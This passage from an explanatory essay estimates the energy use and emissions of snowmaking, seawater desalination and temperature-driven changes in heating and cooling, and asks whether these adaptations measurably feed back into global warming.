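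Suppose a snow gun draws 20 kilowatts and can freeze 16 cubic metres of water an hour at −8 °C but only 4 at −2 °C. Each cubic metre then takes 1.25 kilowatt-hours to freeze at −8 °C and 5 at −2 °C. Pumping the water 500 metres uphill adds about 2 kilowatt-hours in both cases, for totals of about 3.25 and 7. *Will artificial snow save the ski industry in the long run* (Aversa, 2026) describes how resorts save energy by making snow in the coldest hours available. Warming leaves them fewer of those hours.

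### Canada

Knowles, Scott and Steiger (2024), in *Sustainability of snowmaking as climate change (mal)adaptation*, made the first national estimate of the resources that snowmaking uses. They applied a central estimate of snowmaking efficiency to Canada's ski areas and calculated emissions from the carbon intensity of each province's grid. They estimate that in an average winter Canada uses 478,000 megawatt-hours of electricity and 43.4 million cubic metres of water to make just over 42 million cubic metres of snow, and emits 130,095 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

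The two volumes seem inconsistent, because a cubic metre of machine-made snow usually contains only about half a tonne of water. Losses to wind, evaporation and leaks could explain part of the difference. Energy per cubic metre of water, about 11 kilowatt-hours, is probably safer for comparisons with other countries than energy per cubic metre of snow.

Dividing the emissions from Canadian snowmaking by the electricity it uses gives an average of 272 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but no large skiing province has a grid close to that average. *Losing our cool* (Scott and Knowles) attributes 96 per cent of the emissions to Alberta, which burns a lot of fossil fuel for electricity. Alberta makes about 39 per cent of the snow, according to *Not All Snowmaking Is Created Equal* (Schneemann), an article on a ski news site. If its resorts use electricity in proportion to the snow they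 make, their power emits about 670 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 18 in the rest of the country. For this reason, *The Future of Canada's Ski and Mountain Destinations* (Knowles, 2023) concludes that a national total is too coarse to show whether snowmaking is maladaptive.

Knowles and colleagues expect Canadian resorts to need 55 to 97 per cent more machine-made snow by the 2050s, depending on the emissions scenario, with electricity and water use rising in proportion. On today's grids, emissions would grow to about 200,000 to 260,000 tonnes, but the researchers expect them to fall substantially because the provinces plan to clean up their electricity. Schneemann puts emissions at about 4,700 tonnes, even with 81 per cent more snow. This implies roughly 5 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, so it depends on Alberta meeting its targets almost completely.

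The projections also assume that equipment efficiency and the area of slopes with snowmaking will stay constant. But Fortune (2023) reported that new guns at Snowshoe Mountain in West Virginia make about twice as much snow as the old ones with a third of the energy, or about a sixth as much energy per cubic metre. Resorts would lose some of that saving if they made snow on more slopes.

### Austria and the rest of Europe

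In the University of Innsbruck's *Sustainability of artificial snow on ski-slopes*, Robert Steiger, who worked on the Canadian estimate, gives about 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for Austria's average electricity and 10 grams for green electricity. Canada's 272 grams is about a third higher than Austria's average and 27 times the figure for green electricity.

Günther Aigner, Marius Mayer and Steiger later surveyed Austrian resorts and published the results in the *Journal of Sustainable Tourism* in 2026. Aigner (2026) summarises them in *Vier Fragen zur Zukunft von Skifahren und Skitourismus*, a talk to tourism managers. Of the 141 resorts surveyed, 30 returned usable data. These 30 account for 34 per cent of the country's skier visits (one person skiing for one day). Scaling up their data to all of Austria gives 280 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 51 million cubic metres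 of water a season for snowmaking. That is 5.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of water, half the Canadian figure.

Earlier estimates for Austria, which relied on models and assumptions, were as high as 950 gigawatt-hours, so the Canadian total may also be too high. But most resorts did not supply usable data for the survey, and Aigner's company advises ski resorts. The Austrian chamber of commerce, WKO, says modern equipment uses 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of snow, which agrees with the survey if each cubic metre of water makes about two cubic metres of snow.

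The estimate of Austria's snowmaking emissions depends almost entirely on the carbon intensity assumed for the electricity. Aigner's talk uses 24 grams per kilowatt-hour, for a mix based on hydropower. *Snowmaking in Austria* (Aigner, Steiger and Mayer, 2025), an earlier version of the survey, gave a total of 2,829 tonnes, which implies about 10 grams. The table applies each intensity to the same 280 gigawatt-hours and adds Canada for comparison. The last column shows how far a new petrol or diesel car could drive for the same emissions.

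| Electricity | Grams of CO₂ per kWh | Tonnes a season | Grams per skier visit | Driving distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, green contracts | 10 | 2,800 | 55 | 0.4 km |
| Austria, hydropower-based mix | 24 | 6,700 | 130 | 0.9 km |
| Austria, average mix | 200 | 56,000 | 1,100 | 8 km |
| Canada, all provinces | 272 | 130,000 | 7,100 | 51 km |

All but one of the 30 resorts have green electricity contracts, but these don't necessarily support the low figures. If a contract buys power from an existing dam, other customers get less of that power and more from gas. Barnett and O'Neill made a similar objection to the desalination plant near Melbourne. Alpine rivers also run low in winter, so a resort that runs its snow guns in December probably causes more emissions than the first two rows show.

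François, Morin and Samacoïts (2023), in *Will we be able to ski in a +2°C world?*, describe a study of 2,234 European resorts they published with colleagues in *Nature Climate Change*. The team modelled natural snow, snowmaking and the electricity it needs, and estimated that this electricity causes emissions of about 80,000 tonnes a year, less than the estimate for Alberta alone. The team expects resorts with snow guns on half their slopes to make 8 to 25 per cent more snow at 2 °C of global warming, depending on the country. Steiger had earlier estimated a rise of 62 to 105 per cent in Austria by 2050. The two teams made different assumptions about slopes and seasons, and the size of the increase is one of the less certain figures in this subject.

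### A loop gain close to zero

*Skiing feedbacks warm the climate* (Peeters, 2023), a commentary on the European study, describes a loop in which resorts respond to declining snow by making artificial snow, which increases emissions. The loop is real but extremely small. Canada's snowmaking accounts for about one in every 300,000 of the roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world emits each year.

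If electricity grids stay unchanged, the extra snowmaking caused by warming in the highest scenario would emit about 126,000 tonnes a year in Canada by the 2050s. If emissions grow steadily to that level over thirty years, they would total about 1.9 million tonnes and warm the planet by roughly a millionth of a degree. As an upper estimate for the world, if each of the roughly 400 million skier visits in a record season caused as much snowmaking as a Canadian visit, on equally dirty electricity, the extra warming would be about 0.000025 °C. If the climate warms by about 1 °C over the same period, the loop gain is 0.000025, or 1/160 of the gain for air conditioning.

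Even that calculation may overstate how much of the growth is due to warming. François and colleagues note that resorts first made snow mainly to even out natural differences between winters. In the Austrian survey, large and wealthy resorts made the most snow, and altitude mattered little. Wealth accounts for much of the demand, as it does for air conditioning in India.

Some argue that the gain is negative, because snow reflects sunlight. Kaser, Maussion and Gurgiser (2017) discuss a study of Tyrol and Styria which found that the cooling from longer snow cover outweighs the warming from snowmaking's emissions between 1979 and 2030. The end date matters because the cooling stops when the snow melts, but the carbon dioxide builds up, so the balance would eventually reverse if resorts kept using fossil electricity.

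### Cold, water and cost

Warming limits snowmaking long before the emissions from snowmaking matter. Winters in the eastern Alps have warmed by about 2 °C since 1960 (Gobiet 2024, *Naturschnee und technische Beschneiung im Klimawandel*). Snowmaking loses the most early in the season. François and colleagues expect resorts to make less snow in November because there will be fewer cold spells, and Rixen, Teich and colleagues warn that snowmaking at low elevations may become critical in November and December.

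Resorts need a base of snow before Christmas, so they must make a lot of it in a few cold nights. Austria has about 44,000 snow guns, and in the survey each ran an average of only 171 hours a season, or about a week. If cold spells get shorter, a resort can buy more guns, but this works only if some cold spells remain.

In the European study, 53 per cent of resorts would face a very high risk of poor snow at 2 °C of global warming without snowmaking. Snowmaking on half the slopes lowers that share to 27 per cent. At 4 °C, it lowers the share only from 98 to 71 per cent. At 2 °C, snowmaking cuts the share from 89 to 9 per cent in the Pyrenees, but only from 80 to 56 per cent in the lower mountains along the French–Swiss border. Scott and Knowles expect ski seasons in Alberta to shorten from 153 to 128 days by mid-century in a high-emission future, even with advanced snowmaking.

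Some machines can make snow in warmer weather, and Aversa reports that one manufacturer has demonstrated this at up to 20 °C. These machines use much more electricity than ordinary snow guns because they freeze the water by refrigeration instead of relying on cold air. Cooling a cubic metre of water from 10 °C and freezing it means removing about 104 kilowatt-hours of heat. A refrigerator that moves three units of heat per unit of electricity would use about 35 kilowatt-hours, more than six times the Austrian average for snowmaking. If resorts adopted such machines widely, snowmaking and its emissions could grow much faster than projected.

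Water supply limits snowmaking locally. Austrian snowmaking uses about 1,000 litres per skier visit. Scott and Knowles estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of the water used in Canada returns to the same watershed in spring, and *Climate Smart Snowmaking*, from the American ski industry's association, NSAA, calls the use "largely non-consumptive". That is fair over a year, but the spring return doesn't help a stream that a resort draws from in early winter, when the flow is low. Resorts therefore store water in reservoirs, which Aversa notes often harm mountain landscapes and ecosystems.

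Resorts and skiers pay for snowmaking, and Aversa puts its annual energy bill in Italy at €50 million to €100 million. He also argues that the success of snowmaking makes the industry complacent about climate change, and that resorts keep investing in guns and reservoirs where even artificial snow may soon be impossible. If he is right, snowmaking could also worsen climate change by weakening support for mitigation, an effect not counted in its electricity bill.

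### Does local snow replace long-distance travel?

Daniel Scott, who worked on the Canadian estimate, argues that snowmaking can reduce emissions overall when millions of people ski nearby "instead of driving or flying to far off ski resorts" or taking another carbon-intensive holiday (*Experts Uncover the Water and Emissions Footprint of Snowmaking*, a press release from the journal's publisher). He and Knowles calculate that a year of snowmaking in Quebec, which runs almost entirely on hydropower, emits about as much as 67 skiers flying from Montreal to Vancouver to ski at Whistler. On the same basis, snowmaking in Alberta would have to prevent about 80,000 such flights a year to offset its emissions.

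The comparison shows how few trips Quebec's resorts would need to replace, but not how many they do replace. Steiger says the answer depends on whether skiers move to distant resorts when local ones lose their snow, and he calls for a more comprehensive analysis. François and colleagues say only that emissions could rise if people travel further for snow. Aigner reports record revenues in Austria during two recent Christmas seasons with almost no natural snow, which suggests that snowmaking keeps skiers coming but doesn't show what they would have done without it.

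A hypothetical resort has 100,000 visits a year, and each visitor drives a 100-kilometre round trip alone in a car that emits 140 grams per kilometre. Its snowmaking emits 1,100 grams per visit, or 110 tonnes a year. If the resort closed, some visitors would stay at home and the others would drive a 300-kilometre round trip to ski elsewhere. If 40 per cent chose the longer drive, keeping the resort open would save about 170 tonnes a year. If only 30 per cent did, keeping it open would add about 250 tonnes. The break-even share is about 36 per cent, and travel affects the result far more than snowmaking does.

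Reliable snow can also attract people from far away. International visitors make about 2.7 million of the 18.2 million annual visits to Canada's ski areas. If someone flies in because snowmaking guarantees good pistes, and would otherwise have holidayed closer to home, the extra travel emissions should be added to snowmaking's total by the same reasoning that Scott uses to subtract from it.

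## Desalination: the energy cost of fresh water

A desalination plant can work through any drought as long as it has seawater and electricity, whereas a snow gun fails when the winter gets too warm. A modern plant uses 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours to make a cubic metre (1,000 litres) of fresh water, somewhat less than Austrian resorts use to turn the same amount of water into snow. The emissions depend mostly on the power supply. At Wonthaggi, near Melbourne, planners expected emissions of more than six kilograms of carbon dioxide per cubic metre with electricity from the local grid, about as much as a new petrol car emits in 45 kilometres.

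### How reverse osmosis works

When fresh water and seawater are separated by a membrane that lets water through but holds back salt, the fresh water flows into the seawater. Pressure on the seawater side slows this flow, and at about 28 bar, the pressure 280 metres down in the sea, the flow stops. This is the *osmotic pressure* of seawater. Higher pressure pushes water back through the membrane and leaves the salt behind, a process called reverse osmosis. *The Future of Seawater Desalination* (Elimelech and Phillip, 2011) describes how a plant does this.

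1. Pumps draw in seawater through screens that keep out fish and debris.
2. Chemicals make fine particles clump together and filters catch the clumps, which would otherwise clog the membranes.
3. A high-pressure pump forces the water against the membranes. The layer that separates out the salt is about 100 nanometres thick and holds back at least 99.6 per cent of it.
4. About half the water passes through. The rest leaves as brine, twice as salty as the sea and still under high pressure, and a recovery device transfers that pressure to the incoming seawater.
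5. The plant adds minerals and disinfectant to the fresh water and discharges the brine into the sea.

### The minimum energy, and why real plants exceed it

Pushing a cubic metre of water against 28 bar takes 0.78 kilowatt-hours. That is enough only for the first drops, because the remaining seawater gets saltier and its osmotic pressure rises. Once half the water has passed through, the pressure needed is about 56 bar. Let u be the 0.78 kilowatt-hours and R the share of the seawater that becomes fresh water. If osmotic pressure rises in proportion to the salt concentration, the thermodynamic minimum per cubic metre is

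minimum = u × ln(1 / (1 − R)) / R

When R is one half, this gives 1.08 kilowatt-hours, and Elimelech and Phillip's more exact figure is 1.06. To reach it, a plant would have to raise the pressure gradually, keeping it barely above the osmotic pressure at every moment. Most plants use a single pump, which must supply from the start the pressure that the saltiest water needs at the end. Even with perfect equipment, that takes

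one stage = u / (1 − R)

or 1.56 kilowatt-hours. A second pump and set of membranes would lower the ideal figure to 1.28, and an infinite number of stages would reach the minimum, but the savings from even the second stage may not repay its cost.

| Seawater, with half of it recovered | Kilowatt-hours per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic minimum | 1.06 |
| Two ideal stages | 1.28 |
| One ideal stage | 1.56 |
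| Membrane stage of a good real plant | about 2 |
| Whole modern plant | 3–4 |
| Wonthaggi, as planned | 4.8 |

Membranes that let water through more easily would save little energy, since good plants already run only 10 to 20 per cent above the osmotic pressure of the brine. Most of the possible saving is in the rest of the plant. Drawing in the seawater, cleaning it and treating the product takes more than a kilowatt-hour per cubic metre, and membranes that resisted clogging would remove much of the need to clean the seawater first. Elimelech and Phillip expect future plants to use less than 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, and Feinberg and colleagues (2013) put the best at about 2.5 already. Lienhard (2018) gives 3 to 4.5 for state-of-the-art plants, so the best figures are probably not typical. Some energy will always be lost, because water moves through a membrane at a useful rate only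 if the pressure exceeds the osmotic pressure, and the excess turns into heat.

The formulas also explain a design that a Los Angeles water agency hopes to use. If R is very small, both give 0.78, because the seawater hardly gets saltier. This doesn't help on land, where the plant would have to pump and clean huge volumes of seawater for each cubic metre of fresh water. On the deep seabed, the weight of the sea supplies the pressure and currents carry the brine away, so the plant only has to pump the fresh water up. The developers expect to use up to 40 per cent less energy than plants on land, according to Engineering News-Record's *California Water Agency Ramps Up Deep-Sea Desalination Plan*, but they have so far tested a pod only in a reservoir.

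### Thermal plants

Older plants, mostly in the Gulf states, heat seawater and condense the vapour. Evaporating a cubic metre takes about 630 kilowatt-hours of heat. Plants reduce this by using the heat from vapour condensing in one chamber to evaporate water in the next. Using the heat ten times would cut the requirement to about 63 kilowatt-hours. Burning natural gas to supply that heat alone would emit roughly 13 kilograms of carbon dioxide per cubic metre. Elimelech and Phillip estimate 1.4 to 1.8 kilograms for a modern reverse osmosis plant.

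The difference is smaller when the plant takes steam that has already driven a power station's turbines, because the only energy lost is the electricity that the steam could still have generated. This is why companies continue to build thermal plants beside new power stations where fuel is cheap.

### Wonthaggi and brown coal

Victoria announced the Wonthaggi desalination plant in 2007, during the Millennium Drought. It can make 150 billion litres a year, a third of what Melbourne uses. The Victorian Government's *EPA Works Approval Application Victorian Desalination Project* puts its average power demand at 82 megawatts, or about 718 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 1.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, that produces 933,820 tonnes a year, or 6.2 kilograms for each of the 150 million cubic metres of water. Pumping the water through an 85-kilometre pipeline to Melbourne's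 network takes another 10 megawatts and brings the total to 7 kilograms per cubic metre.

Wonthaggi's figure is about four times that of Elimelech and Phillip's modern plant. The electricity supply accounts for roughly a factor of three, and the plant's higher energy use accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. Victoria's power stations mostly burned brown coal, which is more than half water. Much of the heat goes into boiling off that water, so the stations turn only a little over a quarter of the coal's energy into electricity. A kilowatt-hour therefore takes about 13 megajoules of coal, which releases about 1.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and mining and losses on the power lines add to that. The plant uses more energy partly because Bass Strait is cool and cold water passes through membranes less easily.

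In its application, the government describes 933,820 tonnes as an overestimate. It expected new gas-fired stations to meet the extra demand, and modelling suggested that the state's average emissions from electricity would fall to 0.96 kilograms per kilowatt-hour by 2020. At that rate, producing a cubic metre of desalinated water would emit 4.6 kilograms, excluding emissions from pumping.

### When renewable power cancels the emissions

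The government promised to match every kilowatt-hour the plant and pipeline use with renewable energy certificates, each representing a megawatt-hour fed into the grid by an accredited generator. *Victorian Desalination Project Assessment under Environment Effects Act 1978* (Minister for Planning, Victoria, 2009) records that the generators had to have started up after 1 January 2007 and that the certificates had to be additional to the state's existing renewable target. At full output the plant and pipeline need about 806,000 certificates a year, roughly the output of 260 megawatts of wind turbines.

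"Carbon neutral" is too strong even if the certificates work perfectly. They cover 94 per cent of operating emissions, leaving about 70,000 tonnes a year, mainly from treatment chemicals and rotting waste. The certificates also exclude 988,350 tonnes from construction. Over 30 years at full output, construction emissions would add only 0.2 kilograms per cubic metre of water, but the plant has run so little that they amount to about 1.9 kilograms for each cubic metre delivered by the end of 2025.

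Barnett and O'Neill objected that the promised wind farms, equal to 70 to 90 per cent of existing renewable capacity, could have cut existing emissions instead. The table shows how each of the four possible combinations would change annual emissions from operating electricity at full output.

| | No new wind farms | New wind farms |
|---|---|---|
| No desalination plant | 0 | −1.05 million tonnes |
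| Desalination plant | +1.05 million tonnes | 0 |

If the state would have built the wind farms anyway, the plant adds 1.05 million tonnes of emissions a year, the same as if it ran on coal. The objection also holds if the wind farms use up money, good sites or grid connections that would otherwise have gone to other renewable projects. It fails if the wind farms exist only because the government needed to answer critics of the plant, since without the plant there would be neither the demand nor the turbines. Barnett and O'Neill's reply assumes that the government would have paid for the turbines even without a plant to defend, but they give no evidence for this. The claim that the plant caused the wind farms to be built also needs evidence, and a certificate shows only that somebody generated the power.

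Australia planned a national emissions cap for 2010 but never introduced it. Under a binding cap, extra demand from the plant would force emissions cuts elsewhere, so neither the plant nor the certificates would change total emissions unless the government also tightened the cap.

California's water department relies on a similar contract. The Los Angeles Times' *California's newest solar project isn't powering homes. It's powering your water* (2026) describes a 105-megawatt solar farm near the Edmonston pumps, which lift water nearly 2,000 feet over the Tehachapi Mountains. The pumps can draw 800 megawatts, so even at noon the panels could supply only about an eighth of peak demand, and the pumps will still draw from the grid. The lift alone takes at least 1.6 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so importing water over mountains can use about half as much energy as desalinating it.

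### The alternatives for Melbourne

Barnett and O'Neill named three alternatives to the plant: highly treated wastewater pumped into reservoirs, rainwater tanks and lower demand. They compared costs but not energy use, which can be roughly estimated from the physics and typical equipment.

| Source | Energy per cubic metre | In a drought |
|---|---|---|
| Wonthaggi, with its pipeline | 5.4 kWh of electricity | Unaffected |
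| Recycled wastewater, with pumping | about 1.5 to 2 kWh | Falls slightly as people use less |
| Rainwater tank with a household pump | about 1 to 2 kWh | Runs dry |
| Shorter showers | Saves about 29 kWh of heat | Still works |

Recycling needs little energy because treated sewage contains only a few per cent as much salt as seawater. If recycled water had replaced all of Wonthaggi's output at the low end of that range, it would have cut emissions by about 740,000 tonnes a year on the 2008 grid. Shorter showers save energy because less water has to be heated. Warming a cubic metre from 15 to 40 °C takes about five times as much energy as desalinating and delivering it, so shorter showers would reduce emissions even if supplying the water took no energy.

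The cost figures also favour the alternatives, but the evidence is weaker. According to Barnett and O'Neill, recycling could supply 42 per cent more water than the desalination plant and a planned 75-billion-litre river pipeline together, at 60 per cent of the cost. That would be about 320 billion litres, or 70 per cent of the water Melbourne uses today, and would probably require nearly all of the city's sewage. The estimate dates from 2003, four years before the state announced either project. For tanks, they cite a finding of lower capital and operating costs than the planned projects, but only for houses with large roofs. The state wanted a supply that did not depend on rain, which recycling would provide but tanks would not.

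Barnett and O'Neill also feared that a large plant would undo the habit of saving water that Melbourne's households had formed in the drought.

### What happened to the idle plants

*Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010) used Santa Barbara, California, to warn against building desalination plants that nobody needs. The city built a plant for US$34 million after a drought, but rain then made it unnecessary. Barnett and O'Neill wrote that the plant had never been used and that the city probably kept it because it had already spent the money. The plant did run from March to June 1992, according to the Montecito Journal's *Desalination Celebrates One-Year Anniversary*, but it was not used again until 2017.

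In the next long drought, the main reservoir fell to 7 per cent of capacity, the city's water manager recalled in TPO's *Santa Barbara's New Water Solution Is the Pacific Ocean* (2017). The city had sold some of the plant's old equipment. In 2015 the council approved US$55 million to restart the plant, and the final bill was US$71 million, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The plant has supplied water since May 2017, uses 40 per cent less energy than the original, and can meet about 30 per cent of the city's demand.

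Santa Barbara restarted its desalination plant because its water supply was unreliable, not because demand had grown. The city's water production fell by about a third, from 16,826 acre-feet in 1984 to 11,422 in 2021 (an acre-foot is 1,233 cubic metres), according to a City of Santa Barbara presentation, *Charles E. Meyer Seawater Desalination Plant* (2023). Southern California had severe droughts long before the climate warmed much, so the unreliable supply can't be attributed to warming alone.

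Besides using electricity, the restarted plant may help the region grow. The neighbouring Montecito Water District signed a 50-year contract for water backed by the plant and has not used its allotment from the state's canals since 2019. In September 2026 its board voted to pursue the sale of about 40 per cent of that allotment to the developers of 4,000 homes, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Montecito Water District to Sell Nearly Half of Its State Water Allotment* (2026). The district's manager called it "a costly supply we don't need". If the sale goes through, the desalinated water will have added to the region's supply instead of replacing imported water.

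Wonthaggi had a similar idle period. It produced 23.9 billion litres during tests in 2012 and nothing more until 2016–17. The Victorian Government says it delivered 505 billion litres between then and December 2025. That is about a third of what it could have made in those ten years. Three orders of 125 billion litres each, from 2019–20 to 2021–22, account for most of it. When water from the first order began to flow, Melbourne's reservoirs were 49.8 per cent full, according to SBS's *Desal tops up Melbourne water storages*. Wet years followed, and by March 2024 the reservoirs were 90.7 per cent full. Rain might have refilled them without the plant, but in 2019 nobody knew that wet years were coming.

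The present drought is a harder test. Storages fell from 78.6 to 67.1 per cent in the year to March 2026, and the government ordered the full 150 billion litres for 2026–27, the largest order so far (Pump Industry, 2026). Each percentage point is about 18 billion litres, so the reservoirs lost roughly 210 billion litres in a year when the plant added 50 billion. At full output, the plant would have roughly halved the loss.

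The criticism that the plants were unnecessary therefore looks weak, but it is still unclear whether something cheaper and cleaner could have done the job. Carpinteria, near Santa Barbara, is building a scheme to purify wastewater and store it underground, which should meet more than a quarter of its water demand, according to WaterTech Online's *CAPP pipeline construction to start in May*.

### World emissions and the loop gain

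Global desalination capacity passed 92 million cubic metres a day in June 2017, according to Lienhard. Running all year, plants with that capacity would produce about 34 billion cubic metres. If they all matched Elimelech and Phillip's modern plant, they would emit about 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If a quarter of the water came instead from thermal plants emitting 13 kilograms per cubic metre, the total would be about 150 million tonnes. These estimates are about 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Many plants stand idle for part of the year or treat water less salty than the sea, which lowers the total, but plants built since 2017 raise it.

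Replacing thermal plants with reverse osmosis would save the most energy in the Gulf, and the new plants could run on solar power. A plant making 600,000 cubic metres a day at 3 kilowatt-hours each needs a continuous 75 megawatts. Solar panels in the Gulf deliver roughly a quarter of their peak output on average, so the plant would need about 300 megawatts of panels, plus batteries or grid power after dark. Water is much cheaper to store than electricity, so the plant could instead run only by day. But to make a day's water in eight hours, it would need three times as many membranes, which would sit idle for the other sixteen.

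Only the growth in desalination that warming causes counts as feedback. In a hypothetical city that uses all the water its rivers provide, population growth adds 90 billion litres to annual demand and a drier climate cuts the rivers' annual supply by 45 billion. The city then needs 135 billion litres of desalinated water a year, a third of it because of climate change. The Gulf states had almost no rivers, so nearly all their growth in desalination comes from population and income. Climate's share is higher elsewhere. In San Luis Obispo County, north of Santa Barbara, officials studying a plant cite reliability more than population growth, according to KCBX's *SLO County study explores desalination as water supply option* (2026). Melbourne Water attributes its latest order from the Wonthaggi plant to hot, dry weather, falling inflows and a growing population.

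Because so much of the world's capacity is in the Gulf, a fifth is a plausible guess for the whole world. If desalination emits an average of 200 million tonnes a year from 2010 to 2050, which is a generous estimate, the total of 8 billion tonnes would warm the planet by about 0.005 °C. A fifth of that is 0.001 °C. The planet warms by roughly 1 °C over the same period, so the loop gain is about 0.001, a quarter of the figure for air conditioning. Even if warming caused all the growth, the gain would be only about 0.005.

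## Does adaptation's energy use warm the planet overall?

Air conditioning, snowmaking and desalination use more energy as the climate warms, but heating uses less. With warming, a household in Chicago may run its air conditioner for an extra week in July and switch on its gas boiler two weeks later in the autumn. Abajian and colleagues call the combined effect of all such changes in energy use on global temperature the *climate adaptation feedback*. Like the loop gain, it is negative if people's responses reduce warming.

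### Why the sign is open

Cooling runs almost entirely on electricity, whereas much of the world's heating comes from burning gas, oil, coal or wood in buildings. Rode, Carleton and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating a social cost of carbon for global energy consumption*, measured how the use of electricity and other fuels responds to temperature. They estimate that by the end of the century, each extra degree of global warming will raise yearly electricity use by 4.5 exajoules (an exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours) and cut the use of other fuels by 11.3 exajoules. Each change is about 7 per cent of the world's current use of that type of energy.

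The saving in fuel at home is 2.5 times as large as the increase in electricity use, but a coal-fired power station typically loses about 60 per cent of its fuel's energy as waste heat. Generating 4.5 exajoules of electricity therefore takes about 11.3 exajoules of coal. If the fuel saved at home were also coal, the two changes would cancel out.

The table shows the net change in yearly emissions for each degree of warming, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming that gas releases 56 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of heat and coal releases 95.

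| Grid that supplies the extra electricity | Heating fuel saved is gas | Heating fuel saved is coal |
|---|---|---|
| Very clean (50 g per kWh) | −0.57 | −1.01 |
| World average (about 480 g) | −0.03 | −0.47 |
| Coal-heavy, like India's (775 g) | +0.34 | −0.10 |

The extra electricity use and the fuel savings also occur in different places. Demand for cooling grows most in countries such as India and Indonesia, while much of the saving in heating is in North America, Europe and China. A calculation that uses global averages could therefore mistake net warming for net cooling, or the reverse.

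### From daily temperatures to global warming

Abajian and colleagues calculated the feedback for each country from energy responses that Rode and colleagues had measured. Rode and colleagues used data on the energy use of homes, offices, factories and farms in 146 countries between 1971 and 2010. They compared each country with itself in years with more or fewer hot and cold days, after removing trends that all countries shared. This gave them the extra energy a person uses on a day of a given average temperature, compared with a day at 20 °C.

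Among the richest tenth of people worldwide, a 35 °C day adds 4.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity use per person, while a 0 °C day adds 1.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity and about 9.4 of other fuels. Poorer people respond much less. In a summary of the study, Rode and colleagues report that very hot days cause almost no increase in electricity use among the poorest 60 per cent, whose incomes are below about $11,300 a year. Fuel use on cold days starts to rise at an income of about $2,800, a quarter of the level at which people begin to pay for cooling. Climate also affects energy use, but less than income does. A 30 °C day raises electricity use by 20 per cent more in Houston than in Seattle, where fewer homes have air conditioning.

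The researchers then projected energy use up to 2099 in 24,378 regions, each about the size of an American county, and let the response to temperature vary as a region became richer and hotter. To isolate the energy use that warming causes, they subtracted from each projection the energy that the same people, with the same incomes, would have used in an unchanged climate.

Abajian and colleagues turned the difference into emissions for 142 countries. For each country and year,

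emissions = (electricity factor × change in electricity) + (fuel factor × change in other fuels)

where each factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, averaged over 2010 to 2018.

Finally, they added up the emissions from 2020 onwards and multiplied the total by 0.0022 °C per billion tonnes of carbon, a figure they had derived from 33 climate model projections. A cooling of 0.12 °C corresponds to a reduction of about 55 billion tonnes of carbon, or 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is about five years of the world's current emissions.

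### The estimate for 2099

In the high-emissions scenario, changes in electricity use add 0.06 °C by 2099 and changes in other fuels subtract 0.18 °C, for a net feedback of −0.12 °C (90 per cent interval −0.35 to +0.073 °C). In a moderate scenario, the net feedback is −0.07 °C, because less warming removes fewer cold days.

The feedback stays negative when Abajian and colleagues change the emission factors. If grids and fuels keep getting cleaner at the rate they did between 2000 and 2018, it is −0.13 °C, because cleaner electricity reduces emissions from the extra cooling. With a single factor for every country and fuel, the effect is 37 per cent smaller.

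The loop gain of about −0.03 for this scenario divides the feedback by all the warming since pre-industrial times. But the feedback includes only responses to warming after 2020, by which time roughly 1.2 °C had already happened. Dividing by the remaining 3.1 °C instead gives about −0.04, with a range from −0.11 to +0.02. The gain is similar in the moderate scenario, where the feedback and the remaining warming are both roughly half as large.

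Emissions fall in 85 per cent of countries, and the savings go mostly to countries that have already emitted a lot. The United States would avoid more than 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2099 without any climate policy, compared with 0.14 billion tonnes in Eritrea. Among 52 countries with long-term climate pledges and falling heating needs, these savings would on average close 20 per cent of the gap between expected and pledged emissions by 2050. Abajian and colleagues argue that the largest historical emitters should therefore set stricter targets, since part of the promised reduction will happen anyway.

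### Testing the result on India

Abajian and colleagues find that warming lowers India's emissions, even though the country is hot and populous and burns coal for electricity. Rode and colleagues expect warming to raise India's yearly electricity use in 2099 by about 145 per cent of what it uses today. But Abajian and colleagues estimate that the use of other fuels falls by more than electricity use rises. In their estimates, electricity use rises by 4.1 exajoules by 2099, which adds 0.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the use of other fuels falls by 7.0 exajoules, which saves 2.7 billion tonnes.

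The electricity figures imply about 220 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, or 790 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is right for India's grid. The fuel figures imply about 390 kilograms per gigajoule, four times what burning coal releases. At coal's rate, saving 7.0 exajoules of fuel would avoid only about 0.7 billion tonnes, so India's emissions would rise by 0.2 billion tonnes instead of falling by 1.8 billion. The claimed saving is nearly as large as India's current emissions from all fossil fuels.

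The global figures have the same problem. Cooling the planet by 0.18 °C through lower fuel use requires saving about 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the 11.3 exajoules per degree applies to 3.1 °C of warming, and the saving grows steadily from zero in 2020, people would save about 1,400 exajoules of fuel by 2099. Dividing the carbon dioxide by the fuel gives more than 200 kilograms per gigajoule. The scale on Abajian and colleagues' map of their fuel factors goes up to 1,300 kilograms per gigajoule, more than any fuel releases when burned for heat.

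If all the saved fuel were coal, the cooling would be about 0.08 °C. With a typical mix of coal, oil and gas, which emits 70 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, it would be about 0.06 °C, the same as the warming from electricity. This rough check suggests that the fuel factors are too high by at least a factor of two and that the net feedback is much closer to zero than −0.12 °C. Rode and colleagues had already judged the feedback through carbon dioxide "probably immaterial". Abajian and colleagues note that their result is 25 times as large as the one implied by a rough calculation in that earlier study, which would be about 0.005 °C of cooling.

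The energy figure for India is also uncertain. A saving of 7.0 exajoules is about half of all the fuel that Indian homes, farms and businesses burn directly today, and much of that fuel goes to cooking and industry. Rode and colleagues estimated how energy use varies with income and climate across many countries, so their figure for India partly reflects behaviour elsewhere.

### A model that finds extra warming

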